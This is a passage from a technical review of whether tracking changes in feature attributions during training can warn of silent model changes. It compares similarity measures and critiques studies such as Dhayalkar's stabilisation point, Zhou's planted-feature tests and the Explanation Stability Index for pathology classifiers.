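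Whether attribution scores keep their sign can greatly affect how similar two explanations appear. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) compared the integrated gradients of a trained digit classifier with those of the same network after replacing its weights, layer by layer, with random numbers. The rank correlation fell to 0 with signed scores but stayed close to 1 with absolute values, which would suggest that the explanations had nothing to do with what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses both versions to compare explanations from different models, and a monitor could do the same with almost no extra computation.

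The high correlation had another cause. About 80 per cent of the pixels in these pictures are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them a score of zero in any network, so the two maps automatically agree on most pixels. Sundararajan and Taly found that two random positive vectors correlate at more than 0.8 if the same half of their entries are zero. They avoid the problem by comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline. For the same reason, a monitor of text should leave out padding, the filler tokens that bring short sentences up to a fixed length.

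Even on the remaining pixels, the correlation of absolute values levelled off at about 0.4. The formula for integrated gradients includes the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), which is the same for both networks. Two random vectors multiplied by the same picture had an average correlation of 0.424, so two networks with nothing in common would have a drift of about 0.58 on this scale, rather than 1. Gradient×input contains a similar factor, so its drift scores probably have a similar ceiling.

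Noise pushes drift in the other direction. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, studied the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common way to compare heat maps. For corresponding patches A and B of two maps, it is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. Binder and colleagues conclude that one can't separate a change in the model from noise in the explainer, and they extend the argument to several other measures. An explainer with noisy gradients can thus have high drift at every checkpoint, so a drift of 0.3 with one explainer may mean less than a drift of 0.1 with another.

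### Other measures of similarity

There is no standard measure. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) note in *COSE* that earlier studies variously used Spearman correlation, SSIM and a correlation of edge patterns. The main options for comparing attributions differ in how much weight they give to large scores.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two attributions token by token, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of the two vectors. Large scores dominate the sum, so the measure depends mostly on important tokens.

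Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the normalised attributions as probability distributions p and q. With their average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/mⱼ)

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no tokens. It depends on ratios, so it gives small scores more weight than cosine similarity does.

The table applies these measures to the five-token example. In the last row, the attributions become (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02).

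| Change | Attribution moved | 1 − Spearman | 1 − cosine | JSD | Top-two overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two tokens swap | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.036 | 1 |
| Bottom two tokens swap | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Top token gains share | 0.30 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.075 | 1 |

The swap at the bottom is a minor change under both cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The two measures give opposite orders for the size of the other two changes, so a monitor could rank the same checkpoints differently depending on which measure it uses.

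Top-k overlap measures only how many of the k highest-scoring features two checkpoints share. It is unaffected by noise among unimportant features, but as the last column shows, it also misses changes among the features that stay in the top k. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists stricter versions that count a feature as shared only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The result also depends on the formula used. If two top-ten lists share nine features, the shared fraction is 9/10, while the Jaccard overlap, which divides by the number of distinct features across both lists, is 9/11.

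Neely and colleagues point out that choosing k is difficult. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) uses sentences with an average of 21 tokens, of which people highlighted about four as important. Setting k to ten would select nearly half the tokens in such a sentence. The paper's agreement score excludes tokens that no method puts in its top k, since agreement about irrelevant tokens would inflate the score.

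Chlenski and colleagues compare explanations using the squared Pearson correlation, r², of signed occlusion scores pooled over all inputs. Two versions of one language model, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, had an r² of 0.956 for their outputs but 0.826 for their attributions. If every score reversed its sign between checkpoints, r² would still be 1, so a monitor that relied on it would miss the change.

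### The Explanation Stability Index

Another problem with heat maps of pictures is that cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not account for how far attribution moves. This distance matters because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object. If all the attribution moves from one pixel to the next, the cosine similarity drops to 0 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence jumps to 1, just as if it had moved to the opposite corner. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, multiplies the amount of attribution moved by how far it moves, so it distinguishes the two cases.

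Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, combine this distance with five other measures. They study classifiers of tissue images that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled images after deployment, and compare the heat maps from before and after the adjustment. They first rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The Explanation Stability Index is then

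ESI = (SSIM + cos + ρ′ + IoU + (1 − KLₙ) + (1 − EMDₙ)) / 6

- SSIM is the structural similarity.
- cos is the cosine similarity.
- ρ′ = (ρ + 1)/2 is the Spearman correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- IoU is the Jaccard overlap of the top 20 per cent of each map.
- KLₙ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), averaged over both directions.
- EMDₙ is the earth mover's distance.

The subscript n means that Bahumanya and colleagues cap the last two at a fixed maximum and divide by it. An unchanged explanation has an ESI of 1, so 1 − ESI can serve as a drift score.

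The weights are equal so that nobody can tune the index to favour a particular result. Changing the balance between the similarity terms and the two divergence terms did not change the ranking of 17 adaptation methods. The ranking depended more on the explainer, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rankings under integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

The index has no fixed value that marks two explanations as unrelated, and it can be well above zero when they are. For two independent maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity is about 0.75, ρ′ is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.11. The index also can't show what kind of change took place, because it combines several measures into one number. When Bahumanya and colleagues looked at the measures separately, some methods had less overlap between the top regions and a larger earth mover's distance. This indicated that the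 attribution had moved to other parts of the image and had not just become stronger or weaker.

### Which checkpoint to compare with

Comparing each epoch with the previous one, as Dhayalkar does, detects sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose the top token in the example loses 0.01 of the attribution to the second token at every checkpoint, while ordinary noise shifts about 0.02 each time, so no single comparison stands out. After 20 checkpoints, the two tokens have swapped places, and a comparison with the starting model shows that 0.20 of the attribution has moved.

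Noise also accumulates, but more slowly. If the random movements are independent, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of checkpoints, so after 20 it is about √20 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09. By then, the steady shift is larger than the noise. A comparison with the starting checkpoint needs a noise floor measured over the same number of checkpoints, since the floor for neighbouring checkpoints would be too low.

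The starting model is a sensible reference for fine-tuning, and Bahumanya and colleagues use it for adaptation after deployment. It is less useful when training begins with random weights, because its attributions are meaningless. The same problem can arise in fine-tuning if engineers add a new output layer with random weights. In both cases, an early checkpoint that already performs reasonably well is a better reference.

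Daroya and colleagues use 1 − SSIM to measure how much explanations differ between checkpoints and the final model. They are testing explainers, on the principle that an explanation should change when the prediction does, so they count only images on which the two models' predictions differ. A monitor for silent change needs the images they exclude, on which the predictions agree.

In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) group the final model's internal features into 32 recurring visual patterns, such as the diagonal stroke of a 7. They then measure how much Grad-CAM heat falls on each pattern and how this changes between successive checkpoints. This shows which parts of the picture gained or lost importance, which a single drift score cannot do. But the patterns come from the finished model, so the method can only analyze a training run after it ends. To use it during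 training, the patterns would have to come from an earlier checkpoint.

Every choice of reference misses some changes. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) identifies which ones are missed in streams of data, where the reference is a window of past examples. A fixed reference window misses a cycle that repeats exactly once per window of new data, as long as the average stays the same. Similarly, if what a model relies on changes and then changes back between two checkpoints, no comparison of saved copies will reveal it.

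Engineers can compare a checkpoint's attributions with those from the previous checkpoint, the start of training and any checkpoint in between. Once the attributions have been computed and saved, these comparisons add very little time.

### Dividing by the change in representations

A change in explanations may be easier to interpret next to a change in something else. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose a ratio called relative representation stability. They slightly perturb an input x to get x′, keep only perturbations that leave the predicted class the same, and compute

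max over x′ of ‖(eₓ − eₓ′)/eₓ‖ / max(‖(hₓ − hₓ′)/hₓ‖, ε)

Here e is the attribution, h is the representation, and the double bars mean the size of a vector. The numerator is the relative change in the explanation, and the denominator is the relative change in the representation. A high value means instability, despite the measure's name. Earlier measures divided by the change in the input, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change if the model processes two similar inputs differently. A third version divides by the change in the output scores.

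All three versions of the ratio are defined for perturbed inputs to one fixed model. To adapt the ratio to training, one could compare the same input at two checkpoints instead of comparing x with x′. The input version then becomes useless, because the input doesn't change. The representation version can mislead, because a harmless rescaling of the hidden units can hide a shift in what the model relies on. Suppose the attributions change by 80 per cent and the representation by 10 per cent, which gives a ratio of 8. If training has also multiplied the hidden units by ten, with no effect on the output, the representation may have changed by 900 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 0.09. Plotting the two changes as separate curves avoids this problem.

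Relative changes also exaggerate shifts in small scores. In the five-token example, the numerator is 0.78 when the top two tokens swap and 0.60 when the bottom two swap, although the second swap moves a tenth as much attribution.

### Delta-Audit

Hemmat and Fatemi relate changes in attributions to changes in outputs. With Δφⱼ as the signed change in feature j's score from the old version to the new, and Δf as the change in the explained output, they compute two measures:

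- Delta conservation error is the average over all inputs of |Σⱼ Δφⱼ − Δf|. It is zero when the changes in attribution add up to the change in output.
- Behaviour–attribution coupling is the correlation, across inputs, between the total attribution change Σⱼ |Δφⱼ| and the size of the output change |Δf|.

They also measure the Jaccard overlap of the top ten features and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The 45 comparisons cover five kinds of classical model, each with three changes of setting, on three small data sets (breast cancer, wine and handwritten digits).

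The coupling reached 0.998 on the breast cancer data when a support vector machine (a method that separates classes with a boundary) switched to a different form of boundary. But high coupling is undesirable when monitoring for silent change, because it means that the outputs changed along with the attributions and could have been used to detect the change. If a model shifts its reliance from one input to another that always has the same value, Δf is zero for every probe input and the coupling is undefined.

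Coupling can also be high when hardly anything has changed, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. One change to the support vector machine's settings only replaces one rule for choosing the kernel width with another, and Hemmat and Fatemi describe it as cosmetic. Yet its coupling on the wine data is 0.956, and they list it among the large structural changes.

In five comparisons, the top ten features were identical and the conservation error was exactly zero. Three of these changed only the search procedure of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the same neighbours either way. Another changed the kernel-width rule on the breast cancer data, where both rules give practically the same width because the data are standardised. The fifth changed the number of features a random forest considers at each split from √13 to log₂13, and both round down to 3. So in all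 five, the old and new versions were probably the same function. These results confirm that the software reports no change when there is none, but they don't show how much change to expect between models that differ in harmless ways.

Some of the other numbers also depend on the set-up. The wine data have only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists share at least seven, and their Jaccard overlap cannot fall below 0.54. Random forests had an average attribution change of 36, against 2 for support vector machines, but the two models' outputs are on different scales. Hemmat and Fatemi score a random forest by its log-odds, which can reach about 21 when all its trees agree.

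These classical models had at most 64 features, and each comparison involved two finished versions trained with one random seed. Occlusion takes little compute at that size but a lot for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels.

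## What have studies that tracked attributions during training found?

Several studies have tracked attributions through training, and in some the attributions changed while accuracy stayed nearly level. None of these studies measured how much warning an alarm set in advance would give. Most used small classifiers, and the results depended heavily on the attribution method and on how the researchers summarised its scores.

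### When explanations settle down

The experiment closest to the proposed monitor is Dhayalkar's. It follows explanation drift, here the average change in the rank order of each sentence's token attributions, and looks for the epoch at which drift becomes small. Dhayalkar calls this epoch the Reasoning Stabilization Point. With Dₜ as the drift between epochs t − 1 and t, it is the smallest t for which

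(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the median of all the drift values in the run, so nobody has to tune it on other data.

In the five-epoch runs of DistilBERT and MiniLM on the SST-2 (sentiment) and QNLI (questions and answers) data sets, drift fell early and the stabilisation point was always epoch 3. Peak accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points higher than accuracy at epoch 3. Dhayalkar concludes that explanations settle before accuracy levels off or at the same time.

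However, the rule would give epoch 3 for almost any run of this length. Five epochs produce four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, the two middle values are D₃ and D₄, so the median is

τ = (D₃ + D₄)/2

The window that starts at epoch 2 averages (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is always above τ because D₂ is larger than D₄. The window that starts at epoch 3 averages (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals τ, and the rule accepts a value equal to the threshold. The rule therefore selects epoch 3 for drift values of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and also for 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37, although the explanations have hardly settled in the second case.

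Drift doesn't have to fall steadily for epoch 3 to be chosen. If D₂ is the largest of the four values, the median is the average of the next two largest. (D₃ + D₄)/2 can't exceed that, so the window at epoch 3 always qualifies. The window at epoch 2 can qualify first only if drift drops to its lowest value at epoch 3 and then rises again. Finding epoch 3 in every run therefore shows little more than that drift was highest when Dhayalkar first measured it.

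The rule has other odd consequences:

- Dhayalkar also describes it in words, as the epoch after which drift stays below the threshold for consecutive epochs. If each value has to be below the threshold, and not just their average, a steady fall always gives epoch 4.
- In longer runs with a steady fall, the point moves to about the middle. It would be epoch 6 of 10, or epoch 11 of 20.
- The same rule would find that almost anything else had settled at epoch 3 too, such as the loss, provided that its changes from one epoch to the next became steadily smaller. It therefore can't show whether explanations or performance settled first.

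A monitor also couldn't use this threshold during training, because the median depends on epochs that haven't happened yet. A fixed threshold taken from earlier, ordinary runs would avoid all these problems except the ambiguity in the wording. Saving checkpoints within the first epoch would also help. Dhayalkar's first comparison is between epochs 1 and 2, after the model has seen all the training data once, so the series probably misses the period of fastest change.

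### Planted shortcuts

Dhayalkar used the same models and tasks to test a planted shortcut, a token that revealed the label in most training examples. The table compares validation accuracy (in per cent) in the shortcut runs and the ordinary runs, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and task | Ordinary, epoch 3 | Ordinary, peak | Shortcut, epoch 3 | Shortcut, peak | Difference in peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
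| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.21 | 91.21 | 88.03 | 89.87 | 1.34 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.08 | 88.91 | 83.51 | 84.56 | 4.35 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.40 | 92.09 | 89.68 | 90.63 | 1.46 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.16 | 91.39 | 88.55 | 88.82 | 2.57 |

The stabilisation point was again epoch 3 in every run, so it did not distinguish the models with a shortcut from those without one. The drift curve was also poorly suited to detecting the shortcut. Its probe set consisted of validation examples without planted tokens, so the shortcut could affect the curve only by changing how the model ranked the ordinary words. The share of attribution on the planted token did reveal the shortcut, but measuring it requires knowing the token in advance.

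Peak accuracy was also 1.3 to 4.4 points lower in the runs with the shortcut than in the ordinary runs, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.6 points. The models probably learned less from the words because they could already predict most of the labels from the token. An engineer who had only the contaminated data would have no ordinary run to compare with, and might accept 84.6 per cent as a normal result for DistilBERT on QNLI. But anyone who knew the model's usual score on this task would have noticed the drop.

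Dhayalkar did not measure how the shortcut affected the models' answers, so the lead time cannot be calculated. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping at the stabilisation point could make a model more robust on unfamiliar data, but reports no results on such data. Stopping there would have lowered validation accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

Dhayalkar acknowledges that the models are small and the runs short, and that larger models or longer runs could go through several periods of stability. A different explainer or similarity measure could also produce a different drift curve. Scores for single tokens don't capture how a model combines words, and real shortcuts may be subtler than a planted token. Dhayalkar therefore recommends using drift only alongside other evidence.

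In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, an older study, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested more strictly whether attributions follow a model's growing reliance on a planted feature. They trained image classifiers on photographs of two similar bird species, but replaced the labels with random ones and altered every picture with a positive label in the same way, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. Because the labels were random, a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Any rise in test accuracy showed that the network had come to rely on the altered region, so the share of attribution on that region should have risen too.

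Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way and computed the share at intermediate epochs with five explainers: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the picture). The share rose consistently only for SHAP applied to watermarks. For the other combinations of explainer and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy. A monitor using one of them could have missed a network's growing dependence on an artefact, even though the researchers knew where to look.

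The finished networks gave similar results. About 70 of them reached over 95 per cent accuracy, so nearly all their attribution should have been on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution on a region that covered 40 per cent of the picture. The explainers also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can base a negative answer on that absence.

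In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the birds keep some of their connection with the labels. Suppose that the original label survives with a probability of 0.8. The birds alone then allow at most 80 per cent accuracy, while the watermark allows 100 per cent and guessing gives 50. Averaging each source's contribution to accuracy over both orders of adding them gives their Shapley values:

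- Watermark: ½ × [(1.0 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- Birds: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1.0 − 1.0)] = 0.15

The watermark should receive at least 0.35/0.50 = 70 per cent of the credit, or more if the network uses the birds poorly. This minimum falls as the birds become more informative. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other alterations, and many combinations fell outside the permitted range. These were separate networks, not checkpoints of one run, but a monitor that looks for shifts in reliance needs the same ability to show how a network divides its reliance between two sources.

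Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the explainer finds it. For a monitor, this check would have to cover the whole training run, because an explainer that highlights the feature in the finished model may still fail to show when the model began to use it.

### Changes while accuracy is level

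In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) used statistical tests instead of attributions to follow what a network uses. They started from features that people had defined, such as how irregular the border of a skin lesion is. After each epoch, they took test images with the same correct label and checked whether a feature's value was statistically related to the network's predictions. If it was, they counted the feature as used. Because such tests can give false positives, they ran three different ones and took the majority verdict.

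Their simplest task had 100 input features, of which only the first and last mattered. A small network reached 87 per cent accuracy by epoch 13, the same as a linear model, and stayed there for about 20 epochs. Plots showed that its decision boundary, the line between inputs it assigns to different classes, became sharper during this time. After about epoch 30 the boundary began to bend and accuracy rose again. The network was changing internally while its accuracy was flat, but the count of features it used would not have given early warning of the change. The count stayed at three during the plateau and fell to the correct two only after epoch 45, about 15 epochs after accuracy had begun to improve.

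A second network learned to tell handwritten threes from eights. Its 20 input features were each picture's distances from the average pictures of the ten digits and of ten kinds of clothing. Accuracy hardly improved after epoch 70, but the network kept changing which features it used until training ended at epoch 500. By then it had stopped using more than half of them and relied mostly on the distances to the three, the eight and, unexpectedly, the six. Penzel and colleagues found the measurements of feature use noisy, and by one of their three tests, the network used nearly all the features throughout. The network's later behaviour doesn't show whether the changes after epoch 70 mattered.

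The most realistic task was to detect melanoma in a collection of over 33,000 skin images. Penzel and colleagues compared a network trained from scratch with one that had already learned to classify everyday photographs, and checked which of twelve features each network used after every batch of training images. After about 200 batches, both used about 60 per cent of the features, including known sources of bias such as the patient's age and coloured patches in the picture. Among the medical features, however, the pre-trained network made more use of irregular borders, while the other used certain structures visible under a skin microscope. A second run from scratch gave very similar results, so the difference was probably not just due to chance.

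This method requires a list of features in advance, and it can't show that changing a feature would change the prediction. Both melanoma networks appeared to use the image's identification number in the archive, which is not visible in the picture. The numbers are consecutive, so they indicate which collection an image came from, and the networks were probably responding to differences between the collections. Each test took about 2 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for a training step.

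Changing a feature directly avoids the problem of mere correlation. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) does this during training. After every epoch, the researchers changed the hair colour in a photograph of a young person and measured how strongly the network's output responded. They also recorded the epochs at which the change reversed the network's answer. Both networks they plotted classified the original photograph correctly after every epoch, so checking those answers alone would not have shown how much they depended on hair colour. This is good evidence that a network can answer correctly while its sensitivity to a feature develops, although it comes from a single photograph and a feature chosen beforehand.

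### Trends in ordinary training

A monitor that doesn't know which feature to watch could follow general properties of the attributions instead. Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks*, followed two such properties with LRP and Grad-CAM. One was the overall size of the scores. The other was their entropy, which measures how widely the attribution is spread over a picture:

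H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the attribution on pixel j. Attribution spread evenly over four pixels has an entropy of 2, and attribution entirely on one pixel has an entropy of 0.

As training went on, the networks' attribution scores grew and became more concentrated, as measured by falling entropy. This happened whether or not the network was overfitting (fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones). A monitor that treated either trend as a warning would therefore raise false alarms in healthy runs. It would first need a baseline for how these trends usually progress, so that it could flag departures from it.

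The rise in score size may be detectable without an explainer. With LRP, larger outputs tend to produce larger scores, and a classifier's outputs usually grow as it becomes more confident, so the outputs alone would show much the same trend.

The evidence on overfitting is limited to two data sets. According to Terzieva and colleagues, the networks fitted well on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and overfitted slightly on CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs. Any effect of overfitting therefore can't be separated from the difference between the data sets. The correlation between the attribution measures and performance differed between the two, but that could happen without any change in the attributions. When a network overfits, its performance on new images stops improving, and anything that continues to rise will correlate with it less. Grad-CAM's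 scores were so volatile that they gave no significant results.

### The same training run with different explainers

When scores are volatile, it is unclear how much of the measured change comes from the network and how much from the explainer. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, examined this with three image networks that classified chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final layer of each pre-trained network for ten epochs, then all the layers for ten more. They compared the heat maps at epoch 8 with those at epoch 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both checkpoints.

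Elangovan and Ting used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in an activation map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each map a single weight computed partly from higher-order gradients. To compare two heat maps, they marked every position with at least a fifth of the maximum heat and computed the Jaccard overlap of the marked areas. They also computed the ordinary correlation between the maps. Higher values on either measure mean less change.

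| Explainer | Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

The heat maps changed in all three networks, even though the comparison included only images that the network classified correctly both times. Measured by heat map overlap, InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that researchers should name the explainer and check a second one before calling a network's explanations stable.

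The change of ranking is not very robust, because it depends on tuberculosis, which has 53 per cent of the weight in the averages but makes up only 4 per cent of the test images. Without tuberculosis, the same weights would put DenseNet201 slightly ahead under LayerCAM too, by 0.79 to 0.78. In the separate results for each category, the ranking of the two networks changes only for pneumonia. The explainer's effect on the amount of change is more consistent. InceptionV3 had less overlap under Grad-CAM++ than under LayerCAM in every category, and for COVID-19 the overlap was 0.40 rather than 0.72. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would therefore raise an alarm for COVID-19 under Grad-CAM++ but not under LayerCAM, even though the two explainers are closely related.

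The choice of similarity measure matters even more here. With either explainer, correlation ranks the three networks in exactly the opposite order from overlap. One possible reason is that a low cut-off can mark most of the picture. If two unrelated heat maps each mark 80 per cent of it at random, their expected overlap is about 0.8/(2 − 0.8) = 0.67. A high overlap may therefore mean only that both maps are diffuse.

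This experiment also provides only partial evidence of silent change, in which heat maps change but performance does not. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines the share of disease cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two checkpoints. ResNet50V2's rose from 0.911 to 0.959. Only DenseNet201's was nearly level, at 0.935 and 0.941, so it provides the best evidence of silent change. Both explainers build their maps from hidden activations, which could not change until training of the earlier layers began at epoch 11. It is therefore uncertain whether DenseNet201's maps changed because the network used different parts of the X-ray or because it encoded the same parts differently.

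Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, treat drift in explanations between checkpoints as a fault of the explainer, whereas Dhayalkar treats it as information about the model. Sengupta and colleagues argue that explanations should stay much the same when training changes the model only slightly. They score this as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the distance between the explanations at successive checkpoints. They tested explainers on brain recordings, motion-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand, with ten random initialisations.

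Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that always gives the same answer has no drift but is useless. In their results on the brain recordings and the electricity data, a baseline that assigned random scores drifted less between checkpoints than integrated gradients, SHAP and two other standard explainers. For the electricity data, the drift was 0.44 for random scores and 0.93 for integrated gradients. The numbers need some caution, since one of the drift values is negative, which a distance can't be. They still suggest that a monitor should include a random explainer for comparison.

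Sengupta and colleagues also used their score to choose a checkpoint in a simulation of electricity demand, and the one they chose was also the one with the lowest loss. They present this as a sign that the method does no harm when training is stable, but it also means that the explanations made no difference to the choice in this case.

Researchers have also tracked attributions to describe how models learn, without attempting early warning. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction*, studied four models that predict whether a T cell receptor, a protein on certain immune cells, will bind to a given peptide (a short piece of protein). They recorded an importance score for every position in a fixed set of examples at each checkpoint, then grouped positions whose scores rose and fell together. They could compare the explanations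 with 388 experimentally determined receptor structures, which show which parts of the molecules touch. Most studies of this kind lack such an independent standard.

A receptor has two chains, alpha and beta. In models that did not receive information about the molecule that presents the peptide to the receptor, explanations for one chain tended to improve during training as those for the other got worse. Accuracy alone would not reveal this pattern, which suggests that the models had trouble learning from both chains at once. Supplying the missing information might help, as it did in the models that received it.

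Some of Li and colleagues' other findings are harder to interpret. They count a position as active at the checkpoints where its importance is high compared with its own history. Like Dhayalkar's median, this threshold comes from the run itself, so every position counts as active at some point, even if it never mattered much. They also report that the one convolutional network relied more on the peptide and the three transformers more on the receptor. But the main comparison used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and other methods for the transformers, so part of the difference may come from the methods.

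## Does a change in explanations show that something has gone wrong?

Explanations can change during training while accuracy stays nearly level. To decide whether to intervene, engineers who notice this need to know whether changed explanations mean the model has become worse, and whether unchanged explanations mean it is still sound. The evidence so far supports neither conclusion. Most of it comes from finished models rather than training runs, and most of it concerns image classifiers.

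### Changed explanations without worse performance

Bahumanya and colleagues ran the largest relevant test, on tissue-image classifiers that keep adapting after deployment. The images being explained stay the same, so any difference in the heat maps is explanation drift, as it would be in training. Their 2,958 runs covered five network architectures, two image collections and 17 adaptation methods, including a baseline that changed nothing.

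They measured performance by AUC and calibration error. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A classifier that is 90 per cent confident but right only 70 per cent of the time has a gap of 0.2.

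The table shows average results for six methods. An Explanation Stability Index (ESI) of 1 means that the heat maps did not change.

| Method | What it changes | ESI | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Adapt | Averages used by normalisation layers | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Tent | Weights of normalisation layers | 0.849 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| CoTTA | Network weights, guided by a slowly updated copy | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
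| SICL | Confidence only | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| LAME | Predictions, after the network has run | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| T3A | Rule that turns features into a class | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |

Thirteen of the 17 methods changed the heat maps. For 11 of these, the average AUC moved by no more than 0.002, so drift often occurs without measurable loss of performance.

That doesn't prove the drift was harmless. Bahumanya and colleagues measured AUC on images from the hospital to which the classifier had just adapted. A classifier that had begun to rely on that hospital's way of staining tissue could do well there and fail at the next one. They point out that some drift may be appropriate when the stain or scanner differs. The heat maps alone don't show which of these has happened.

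Drift was also greater when a method could alter more of the network. In the three transformer networks, adaptation could change only the last normalisation layers and the output layer, and their average ESI was at least 0.997. In the convolutional network EfficientNet-B3, adaptation could change normalisation throughout, and the average was 0.806. More adaptation steps also produced more drift. Tent's ESI fell from 0.890 after one step to 0.864 after eight. By analogy, a higher learning rate would probably increase drift in training whether or not anything was wrong.

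### Unchanged explanations with worse performance

T3A left every heat map unchanged while AUC fell by 0.134. Bahumanya and colleagues also looked for failures that AUC would not reveal, which they defined as runs where AUC changed by less than 0.02 but calibration error rose by more than 0.05. They found 54 such runs, of which 31 used LAME, 20 used T3A, and 3 were among the 2,610 runs of the other 15 methods.

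The heat maps have to stay the same under T3A and LAME, however bad the answers become, because neither method alters the network that the explainer analyses. A classifier consists of that network, which turns an image into features, and a rule that turns the features into an answer. T3A replaces the rule. It keeps a template of typical features for each class, updates the templates with test images classified with high confidence, and uses them to classify each new image. LAME adjusts the finished predictions so that images with similar features receive similar labels. SICL also works outside the network and has a perfect ESI, but it did not make the answers worse.

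A monitor can avoid part of this problem by explaining the whole path from the input to the answer. This would work for T3A, because its templates act on one image at a time. But LAME's answer for one image also depends on the other images in the batch, so scoring only that image's pixels would leave out part of the cause.

Calibration can get worse unnoticed even if the explainer covers the whole path. Suppose training triples all of a binary classifier's scores. An input that scored 1 now scores 3, so the classifier's confidence rises from 73 to 95 per cent. Its answers and the ranking of inputs stay the same, so accuracy and AUC do too. The attributions also triple, but dividing them by their sum removes the difference, so the monitor detects no drift. If the classifier is right 73 per cent of the time on such inputs, its calibration error there has risen from 0 to 0.22.

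Across all runs, the rank correlation between ESI and the change in calibration error was 0.089 after controlling for the change in AUC. More stable explanations therefore went with slightly worse calibration, the opposite of what a safety signal should show. LAME and T3A may account for this, since their explanations were perfectly stable but their calibration error increased the most. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between heat maps, another measure of drift, had a correlation of 0.33 with the size of the change in AUC, so drift has some relation to performance. Bahumanya and colleagues call ESI an "integrity measure rather than a safety certificate". In their view, a low value is a reason to inspect the model and perhaps recalibrate it or return to the original version, but a high value does not show that the model is safe.

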